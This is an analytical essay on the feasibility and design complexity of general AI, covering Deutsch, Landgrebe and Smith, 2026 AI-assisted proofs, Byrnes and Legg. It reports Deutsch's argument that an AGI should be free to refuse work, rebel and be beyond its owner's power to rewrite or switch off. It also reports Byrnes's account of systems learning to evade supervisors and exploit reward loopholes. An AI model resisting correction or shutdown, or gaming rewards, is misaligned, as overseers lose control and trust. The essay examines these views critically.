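Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, is sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker put it to him that his reason is computational universality. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, and Deutsch regards thinking as a computation. But he sees no sign that AGI is near. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Siskin, summarizes a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that an AI program is the opposite of an AGI.

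In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) begins his case with imitation. An early human who wanted to copy a neighbour making fire had to guess why the neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. Such a guess is an explanation. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the learner has to criticise and replace them. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that all new knowledge comes from such guessing and criticism. He argues that adjusting probabilities can't create new knowledge, because it only chooses among guesses already made. He uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. Since he believes there is fundamentally one way to do that, he calls anything that thinks a person.

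Deutsch then argues that someone looking for an explanation has no test, fixed in advance, that will pick out the right one, and may find along the way that the original question was a poor one. He therefore treats goals as ideas like any others, which a thinker invents and revises during the search.

Deutsch writes that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining them more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also play for the most interesting position, invent a new game or refuse to play. A chess program has none of these other options because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them. Deutsch concludes that fixing a system's objective takes away its generality.

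He calls existing programs Totally Obedient Morons and wants a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application" instead. He argues that developers could not train a system to be disobedient, any more than a school could teach disobedience in compulsory lessons. He expects that they will have to abandon the method behind all of today's leading systems, which is to define a testable objective and train a program to meet it.

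The charge of slavery follows from the claim that a thinking machine is a person. Deutsch says that giving Siri humiliating tasks harms nobody, because Siri doesn't think. But he argues that building an AGI that was compelled to play chess would be as immoral as raising a child to lack the capacity to choose a path in life. Such an AGI, being a person, would be entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some would.

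Deutsch's main evidence that obedience destroys creativity comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years, our ancestors had brains capable of innovation but hardly innovated. He infers that their cultures survived by being copied faithfully, and that adults trained children to dread anything new until the children were in effect AIs programmed to act out a tradition. But nobody observed this training, and small populations might also explain the slow progress. Deutsch credits that explanation to the writer Matt Ridley and replies that population has never been the biggest factor, but his example, ancient Athens, is a single city and therefore thin evidence about so long a period.

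The step from revising goals to refusing them is also open to doubt. A chemist at a drug company can be very inventive about a disease that the company chose. Deutsch could answer that the chemist took the job freely and can leave it. That may be true, but the chemist is still doing creative work on an assigned problem, and the examples of chess programs and prehistoric societies do not settle whether a system can have that creativity without the freedom to leave.

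### Rights in place of control

Deutsch would give AGIs full human rights and the same cultural membership as people, instead of controlling them. He compares making an AGI to raising a child. Most people keep their promises and obey the law for reasons other than fear of punishment. He accepts that some AGIs would be criminals, as some people are, but sees no reason why AGIs that grew up among decent citizens would generally turn out worse than people do.

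The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that nobody could punish a being that can make backup copies of itself, so its promises would not be credible. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, which the original would have to share with it, and that courts could fine an AGI and so reduce its access to resources. He also rejects the fear that AGIs would outthink people as people outthink insects, because universality means that a human brain can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory. He expects technology to remove those limits for both.

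This reassurance is incomplete because universality concerns what a mind can think and implies nothing about what it will want. Children join a culture with inherited attachments and fears that help them fit in, but a program might have nothing similar. The reassurance also depends on people getting the faster hardware at about the same time as the machines.

Under this plan, people would have about as much control over an AGI as they have over each other. A court could fine it, but it would have no owner who could rewrite its goals or switch it off for convenience. A company that wanted its work would have to hire it, and it might turn the job down. Deutsch expects this because he thinks a thinking program must choose its own goals. If he is right, complexity matters little, and even a very short program that could think would be as hard to control as a person.

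Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to Deutsch in September 2025. In the test, a future model, GPT-8, works out a theory of quantum gravity and can tell the story of how it did so and why it decided to work on that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. In remarks quoted by The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that people show they are general intelligences through their stories and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

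Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. A judge would also need some way to check the model's account of its reasons, because a language model can produce a plausible one on request, even if it is false.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith first published their case in the 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Jonathan Simon, in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, called its master argument original and worth philosophers' attention. Saba (2022), who also reviewed the book, thought it was perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument unchanged.

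William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, set out its structure in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. AI is the use of mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
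5. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence, let alone anything greater.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use "complex" as a technical term for systems that evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no stable set of possible states. This meaning differs from description length or the number of parts. They contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex.

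Their main formal idea is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that is not ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The two averages are:

Average over all players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 per round

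Long-run growth for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round

After a hundred rounds, the average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, because a few players have become enormously rich. A typical player has about 0.5% of the starting amount left.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A developer expects a network that makes few errors on its training examples to make few errors later, because later cases should resemble the examples. If the world keeps producing situations unlike the examples, a low error rate in training does not guarantee a low one later. They hold that human conversation and most of human life keep producing such situations, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

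The example from Peters shows a weakness in the argument. The gamble is not ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are different because they lack recurrent patterns. If so, they would have to show that each human ability lacks such patterns, and languages and jobs have a great many. Also, a system can work without a guarantee that it will, just as a new employee can cope with an unfamiliar situation though the employer had no guarantee of it.

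Rapaport finds no proof of the mathematical impossibility either. Landgrebe and Smith compare their thesis with Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Turing proved that such a program would lead to a contradiction, whereas Landgrebe and Smith mostly show that "known" or "existing" mathematics cannot model complex systems. They cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that no suitable new mathematics will come. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that getting past the barrier would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport remarks that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have foreseen calculus. He also points out that a textbook cited by Landgrebe and Smith describes complex systems as algorithmic.

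### Does anyone have to model a mind to train one?

The argument depends mostly on the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to achieve general ability. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies a system's internal procedure, from simulation, which produces the same results by any means. AI needs only simulation, and its results need only fall within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith say that a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings cannot rely on inexact predictions, but people do those tasks with inexact predictions. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we still don't understand feathers but we can fly. Engineers also build steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith count among the complex systems that nobody can fully model.

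Training makes the premise harder to defend, because developers can train a network without a theory of the brain or equations for what the finished network will do. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and describe language models as huge implicit models. They therefore argue instead that the training examples can never be good enough. That objection is about data, and no longer depends on whether anyone can write down a model of the mind.

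Human beings are the obvious counterexample. Evolution had no model of a mind, and every child learns from a limited sample of the past. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. They are strict materialists, so they can't explain the difference between people and machines by appealing to a soul. They do say that much of human skill is unconscious, and that no training data for it could ever exist. But a robot that learns by trial and error creates its own data as it acts, and they would need to show why this could never be enough.

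Landgrebe and Smith argue against Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an essay in which he says that the universality of computation was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. Landgrebe and Smith call his principle an unproved conjecture about physics. They add that simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good objection to copying a particular brain atom by atom, but a much weaker one to trained systems, whose developers do not try to do that.

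### The proofs of 2026 and Deutsch's standard

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long had a formula to estimate how many primes lie below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a very tight limit on the error in such an estimate, and for 167 years nobody could prove it.

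Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It has 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day.

Part of this work looks like what Deutsch calls creativity. Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude then made a suggestion that proved crucial near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Deutsch says knowledge grows through guesses that survive criticism, and a suggestion that survives checking fits that description.

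His defenders can reply that a person chose the problem. Alpöge had been drawn to it since he was a student, and he also told the story of how they solved it, so the proof does not pass Altman's test. Claude agents also wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that they ran largely on their own for eleven days, while people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. But people chose this problem too, and wrote the one-line statement of the theorem that the agents were to prove.

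A result from August 2026 is harder to classify. According to Anthropic, Claude was asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it found a new result about the same mathematics and offered to write it up as a paper. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had asked for that particular result. Deutsch's defenders can say that Claude was still working on an assigned subject, but human researchers often make discoveries this way too.

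Deutsch's defenders might also compare Lean with a chessboard. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so the program has a fixed goal and only has to search for a way to reach it. The comparison is only partly right, because a chess player chooses among a limited number of legal moves, while a mathematician can introduce any definition or intermediate claim that might help. In the Fermat project, the agents wrote those intermediate statements themselves and checked one another's.

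A better defence is that a proof need not explain anything. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written proof runs to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge published no paper to explain the argument and said he could not produce anything readable. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but most cannot yet say why, which falls well short of understanding by Deutsch's standard. However, Alpöge suspects most of the length is unnecessary, and a shorter version may contain an explanation that people can follow.

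Some of Deutsch's followers would not expect any such result to count against their view. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the hope that a person will appear inside a large enough language model with the old belief that maggots arise from meat. They can be this confident because, by Deutsch's standard, a machine that did every assigned job perfectly would only have shown that it was obedient. That may be a reasonable way to define a person, but it makes the view very hard to test by looking at how well machines do assigned tasks.

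Deutsch's claims about how AI improves are easier to test, and they have not held up well. He wrote in 2019 that all the effort that had made AI more capable had gone into narrowing its range of possible thoughts. But Claude, a general-purpose language model that learned from text on every kind of subject, became good enough at mathematics to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Deutsch also argued that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes the person worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. Yet Claude was working towards a goal somebody else had set when it overcame difficulties that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Either Claude was thinking, and creative thought is compatible with an assigned goal, or machines can do some of the most demanding intellectual work without thinking, and far fewer jobs need a person than Deutsch's account might suggest.

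### Can the impossibility argument allow the proofs?

In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that tests with fresh material would show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. As a general statement, the prediction was wrong. Six weeks later, Alpöge announced a proof that could not have been in anyone's training data, because nobody had found one before.

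The proof also avoids their main objection to test results, which is that models have often seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one well-known programming test in February 2026 after its staff audited 138 problems and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Several leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. These are good reasons to distrust a high score, but they do not apply to a problem that had no known solution.

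Landgrebe and Smith can still reconcile their theory with the proofs. Mathematics written in Lean is a logic system in their sense, with strict rules and no changing context, so their theory never ruled out machines doing well at it. On this reading, they can continue to deny that machines will master open-ended conversation or an emergency on a hospital ward.

But the mathematicians who worked on the Riemann hypothesis before 2026 used their brains, which are complex systems, and their work was a clear example of human intelligence. Claude did some of that work without emulating a mathematician's brain. At least one advanced human ability can therefore be achieved without emulation, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to argue their case separately for each of the others. Each case would depend on how orderly the task is, and many paid tasks fall between a Lean proof and a hospital emergency.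 Landgrebe and Smith concede that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

The critics also need to revise some of their views. Rapaport thought in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT only find things that were already in the data, which fits the Riemann proof badly. He also thought that AI would need to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. That fits the proof rather well, since a language model proposed steps and a symbolic program checked them.

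Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about AGI, machines could still take over a large share of paid work. They write in their book that the great challenge is to find new occupations for people whose labour machines will do. They are not worried about controlling those machines, because they hold that a machine can never have a will. Their reason, given in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), is that nobody can model a will mathematically. But a chess program steers towards checkmate without any will, and experiments are needed to find out whether training also produces motives that nobody intended. Rapaport notes that the machine in one of their examples, which cannot understand a pun, might still rule the world.

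## The view that general ability comes from a simple learning method

A third group of writers expects general ability to come from one fairly simple learning method. On this view, the recipe complexity of task-general AI is low. The finished system may be as intricate as an adult's mind, but that intricacy comes from experience rather than design.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the fullest recent case for this view. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that people have a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Byrnes also expects a machine built around that core to be much harder to control than a person, unless someone solves an open problem.

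### One design for every occupation

The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence.

He offers a second argument, about the brain as a whole, for readers who doubt this. The brain's design has to fit in the small human genome, and evolution has had little time to change it since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has an obvious connection with life on the African savannah.

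Byrnes describes the world's eight billion people as copies of basically one design. A person who wants to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot can work it out and improve rapidly within a few hours, without any change to that design. Byrnes expects AI to learn new jobs in a similar way, without people or AI systems having to do research to fit it to each one. Economists tend to expect that people will have to do that research, while many AI researchers expect AI systems to do it. Byrnes's machine would be "educable" in Nilsson's sense, and it would pick up Hanson's many separate tools as it needed them.

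In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post revised in January 2026, Byrnes estimates that over 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more than chance would. The cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it, make up about 80 percent of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, in contrast, work from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run.

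Learning from scratch does not require a simple learning method. The genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes points out that it could supply 50,000 different learning rules to 50,000 parts of the cortex, and every part would still learn from scratch. The claim that the method is simple also depends on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs a roughly similar algorithm.

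### Ferrets, newborns and compressed networks

In the best-known experiment on cortical uniformity, published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain. Using the normal side, they taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. They then showed a light where only the rewired pathway could detect it, and the ferrets went to the spout for light. In a companion study, Sur's group found that cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

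The cortex that normally handles sound had learned to see, but the rewired pathway gave less sharp vision and a less orderly map of line angles than a normal visual cortex does. Something in the tissue or its other connections still suited it better to sound. Sight and hearing are also fairly similar problems, so the experiment does not show that the same piece of cortex could have learned a very different task, such as planning a hunt.

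Byrnes's evidence that the cortex runs one algorithm throughout is mostly anatomical. Some regions have three layers and others have six or more, but the change from one to the other is gradual. He argues that one algorithm with different settings could vary this way, but two unrelated algorithms could not, because the intermediate steps would not all be useful algorithms. He admits that researchers in the field disagree.

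Newborns offer another test, because if the cortex starts out useless, other parts of the brain must produce everything useful that a newborn does. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Evidence from infant behavior is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. In older infants, a useful behavior may already be learned, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds.

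In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) tested the argument from the small genome with artificial networks. A small network, standing in for the genome, took labels for any two neurons in a much larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the small network so that the large one it generated would do a task well. This compressed several standard kinds of network by orders of magnitude, and the generated networks sometimes did nearly as well as fully trained ones before they had learned anything themselves. On harder problems, the compressed circuits also made it easier to learn new, related tasks.

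A short recipe can therefore produce a large and useful circuit. But the skills in this study were innate, and if a small genome can encode innate skills, Byrnes cannot infer from its size that the brain relies on one general learner. The tasks were also far simpler than those in a job.

### Specialised regions and human universals

Several facts about people suggest that the brain is less uniform than this view implies. Damage to one region on the underside of the brain can leave a person unable to recognise familiar faces, while damage elsewhere can take away speech. In 1991 the anthropologist Donald Brown listed hundreds of traits that appear in every known society, including music, jokes and wariness of snakes. If people were only general learners, their societies might differ more than they do.

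However, a fixed location does not prove that a skill is innate. Literate adults have a brain region that responds to written words, in about the same place in most people, and writing is far too recent for evolution to have built it. The region presumably specialises because of what it connects to. Universals are also compatible with Byrnes's theory, because he leaves room for innate drives outside the cortex. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. A general learner then works out how to sing it by trial and error, and every bird of the species ends up with a similar song.

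Language is evidence for both sides. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes cites this to show that the brain does much more than imitate. Linguists who believe in an innate faculty for grammar have cited the same case.

Researchers also disagree about how little evolution had to change to produce humans. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, proposes that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans have four different architectures for sending feedback through the brain, so enlarging a rodent brain would not produce a human one. A rule about the density of ion channels, the pores that let neurons signal, holds in nine of ten mammal species. Humans, the exception, have fewer channels than the rule predicts, and Wack argues that this frees energy for long-range connections. The article is a perspective proposing a theory, which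 is compatible with a short genetic recipe for the brain because a major change of architecture might take few instructions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) emphasises the brain's great diversity of cells, which the same genome also has to produce.

The evidence as a whole supports the claim that the recipe is no longer than the genome. This is a weaker claim than saying that a few people could find the recipe and write it down. A hundred megabytes of genetic information, at fifty characters a line, would be two million lines of code. Byrnes's argument works only if most of that information is about other organs or details that an engineer could leave out.

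### How little it might take

Byrnes nonetheless guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take only about a thousandth of the computation used to train the language models of 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his figure is around 2 × 10^22. He thinks one gaming graphics chip might be enough, although he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ten H100s, each running at its full speed of about 10^15 operations a second, would finish in a little over three weeks.

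Byrnes also expects that very little research will be needed to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over at most two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario by other forecasters, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. The start date is much less certain, and Byrnes tends to say "probably 5–25 years".

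Byrnes's reasoning about research effort starts from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. A language model gets human knowledge quickly by copying text, while a brain-like system would have to learn it from scratch. He thinks that learning is most of the difficulty, and that a system able to reach human understanding could surpass it with slightly more work and longer training.

A commenter disputes this in a long reply beneath the post, pointing out that chess and Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best human, and argues that a weak, inefficient version of the new method would come first. Companies would run it on huge clusters, probably combined with language models, and the world would have more than a year's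 notice. Byrnes answers that a gradual rise would require a bottleneck that lasts through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot see what it would be.

The reply seems stronger on this point, because inefficient first versions are normal in engineering. Byrnes bases his estimate of computation largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he himself writes that nobody knows how the cortex works.

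Perhaps the obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a method already, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he lists a few inventions that could have come earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. In 2025 he also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize, and wrote that a problem that hard can still turn out to have an elegant solution.

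The 2026 proof is far from elegant. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. A short proof may still exist, and so may a short algorithm for intelligence, but this example no longer gives any reason to expect such an algorithm.

### Does ability come from imitation or reward?

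Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would be dangerous because of where its abilities would come from. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says that when a language model produces an output that forms part of a skilful plan, the explanation is 99 percent "because a person would write that here". He thinks a brain-like system would produce such an output because it serves a plan the system wants to carry out, and that past rewards would have shaped what it wants.

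He illustrates the claim with a language model that has to prove a difficult theorem. All the probabilities below are his guesses, and he calls the example somewhat made up. The last column shows each step in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof (Byrnes's guesses) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10^-50 | |
| After imitation learning on text | 0.1% | 156 |
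| After rewards for answers that people or AI judges prefer | 1% | 3.3 |
| After rewards for answers that a program can check | 30% | 4.9 |

Imitation supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or about 95 percent, a little less than his figure of 99 percent. He argues that if imitation had not first made proofs likely, the model would almost never produce one for the later stages to reward.

The calculation depends heavily on the first number, 10^-50, which is the chance of randomly producing one particular string of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of a hundred thousand. A real proof is much longer and would start from a far smaller chance, so the calculation could give imitation almost any share of the credit. Many of the bits credited to imitation also go to very basic abilities, such as putting words in a sensible order. For a user, the later stages turn a model that fails 999 times in 1,000 into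 one that succeeds almost a third of the time.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). By then companies were using much more reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. In his new made-up example, imitation contributed 322 bits, and reinforcement contributed 10 by raising the success rate from 0.1 to 90 percent. He considered reinforcement's role large but imitation's far larger. He also cited evidence from real models. They still reason in mostly readable language, although this kind of reward doesn't require it. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that if a model with this training could solve a problem, the same model without it could usually solve it too, within a thousand or so tries.

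Liu and colleagues (2025) found problems on which the untrained versions failed no matter how many times they tried. Byrnes suspects that these problems need many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 10 percent of the time, its chance of finishing is 10^-20. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, its chance is 36 percent. Byrnes does not count this improvement as a new way of solving the problem, but it is a gain of 65 bits, many more than the 10 in his example, although a long answer is also less likely to appear by chance. He warns that all these papers used older, open models.

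One reader of the 2026 post objected that some bits matter more than others. A model's goals and ways of reasoning matter far more for safety than whether it knows which pastry a certain bakery is famous for, and they may take few bits to change. Byrnes called this a reasonable view of language models. He added that imitation influences goals too, since a model that has learned to continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something like a goal.

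### Motives without social instincts

If language models get most of their ability by imitating people, they also pick up human habits. People who write kindly are rarely planning to betray the reader, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either. Byrnes therefore agrees with most researchers that the niceness of language models up to 2025 was largely real, but he doesn't think it is evidence about a brain-like system.

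Such a system would learn about people without automatically becoming like them. In Byrnes's example, someone sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream a few minutes later. The observer learns how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if he already wants some. Most people also want to fit in with Ahmed, or feel pity for him if he looks sad. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, and thinks an intelligent being without them would see people as one more mechanism to understand and exploit.

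Human drives come from the brain's reward function, which is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and makes food pleasant to a hungry person and pain unpleasant. Byrnes guesses that the part responsible for compassion and for following norms is equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. A programmer who builds a brain-like system will have to write a reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that would not lead the system to try to kill everyone.

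Rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad would not be enough, because a reward that depends on what the supervisor notices cannot distinguish behaving well from not getting caught. Byrnes expects the system to learn to avoid getting caught. Programs also find loopholes in rewards. One that played Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. And because a brain-like system would keep learning as it worked, its aims could change after it had passed a test. A less capable supervisor would also struggle to check its work. If the system had spent six months planning a new company, each of its decisions would rest on knowledge that the supervisor lacked.

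An employer who hires a stranger is also unsure of the stranger's motives, but can assume that the stranger almost certainly has ordinary social instincts. This is why Byrnes expects the machine to be harder to control than a person. The danger he describes comes from a short piece of missing code and has little to do with how complex the machine's mind is. A simpler system without that code might be just as ruthless.

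He thinks the problem has a solution, because human brains run on rewards and most people are not sociopaths, and he studies how the brain achieves this. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he expects programmers to choose a system's innate drives directly. In Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, training first produces the drives, which then produce the behaviour, so something can go wrong at either step.

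The builders could also add imitation. The reply to the first post suggested that a brain-like system would do better if it also learned from an enormous amount of good human text, even though brains do not learn that way. The argument was about the speed of progress, but it applies to motives too. If the text brings human habits with it, the system might start with some of the niceness that Byrnes says it would lack. Those habits might not last, since he predicts that more reinforcement learning will dilute them in language models. Experiments on the motives of trained models provide direct evidence on this question.

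### The forecast and the systems of late 2026

Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, however much training and software their developers add. He says they could not, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help. This test is far stricter than Nilsson's. Almost no individual could pass it, and a machine could replace paralegals and programmers for years without coming close to passing it. So even if Byrnes is right, language models could still become task-general AI, as the term is used here.

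In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Liron Shapira, who had been impressed by the coding agents of early 2026, asked Byrnes whether they had come further than Byrnes expected. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view, but would have guessed less progress if forced to predict it. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". He said that language models may keep improving at some things while always remaining poor at others, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess. He still thought language models struggled more the further a task was from their training data.

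Results from later in the year make that last claim harder to defend. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to infer the goal and how everything works. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Byrnes defines general intelligence as being able to figure out how to do something you don't already know how to do, which this test measures on a small scale.

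The Riemann proof is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. In 2025 he expected language models to help researchers the way programming libraries and search engines do, but Claude's contribution to the proof went well beyond that. Byrnes had answered part of this objection by the summer, when language models were already producing new mathematical results. He wrote that mathematicians could often understand those results with concepts they already had, whereas AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He wanted to see a language model build up a large body of new ideas in the same way. Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains such a body of ideas.

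His best remaining argument is that people can drop a mistaken belief for good and build on the correction for years, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. To update a model, developers have to retrain it on the old material together with the new. Notes can make up for some of this, as Astra's two scores suggest, but the environments in that test involve much less than a career does.

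On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the Riemann announcement, Byrnes (2026) repeated his main view in *My AGI safety research* that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He admits that he finds it hard to turn the limit he sees in language models into concrete predictions, so new results can do little to refute or support his view.

Language models fit the broader idea of a simple learning method fairly well. The long reply estimates that a 30-page guide could convey the core of how they work, though it took years of research to get there. If they become able to do most jobs, general ability will have come from a short recipe and a vast amount of human text, and current models' behavior will be useful evidence about how controllable such systems are. If Byrnes's method arrives first, that evidence will be of very little use, because the new system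 will not have learned its habits from us.

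## Whether doing many tasks requires a complex system: the mathematical results

Byrnes and Hanson disagree about how long a recipe for general ability has to be, and mathematics can set some limits on its length. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, looked for such limits in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Ray Solomonoff had already described a method that quickly learns to predict any sequence a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out. Legg asked whether a short program that computers can run might do nearly as well.

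### A sequence that defeats any predictor

Legg's predictors are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

For every predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. Each symbol in that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier symbols. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever symbol has come up more often, and guesses 0 when the two are level. It starts by guessing 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. The counts are now level, so it guesses 0 and the next symbol is 1. The result is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern that this predictor gets wrong at every step.

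A program that writes the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines that reverse its guesses. If p is the predictor, ω (omega) is the sequence and K is description length, then:

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the length of those few lines, which is the same for every predictor.

Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits. Since p cannot learn ω, the description of ω must be longer than n bits. But it is at most c bits longer than the description of p. Therefore:

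K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a million bits must take about a million bits to describe. Guessing at random does not avoid this requirement, because a program can write whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

Legg also proved that about n bits are enough. Legg's predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. It runs every program of up to n bits and stops waiting once that many have printed their next symbol. It then discards those whose output does not match the symbols so far and copies the next symbol from one that does. Without the stored number, it would not know when to stop waiting, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general method can identify them. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so the number takes at most n + 1 bits, plus a few to mark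 where it ends. The simplest predictor that learns everything up to n bits therefore has a description of between about n and about n + 2 log₂ n bits.

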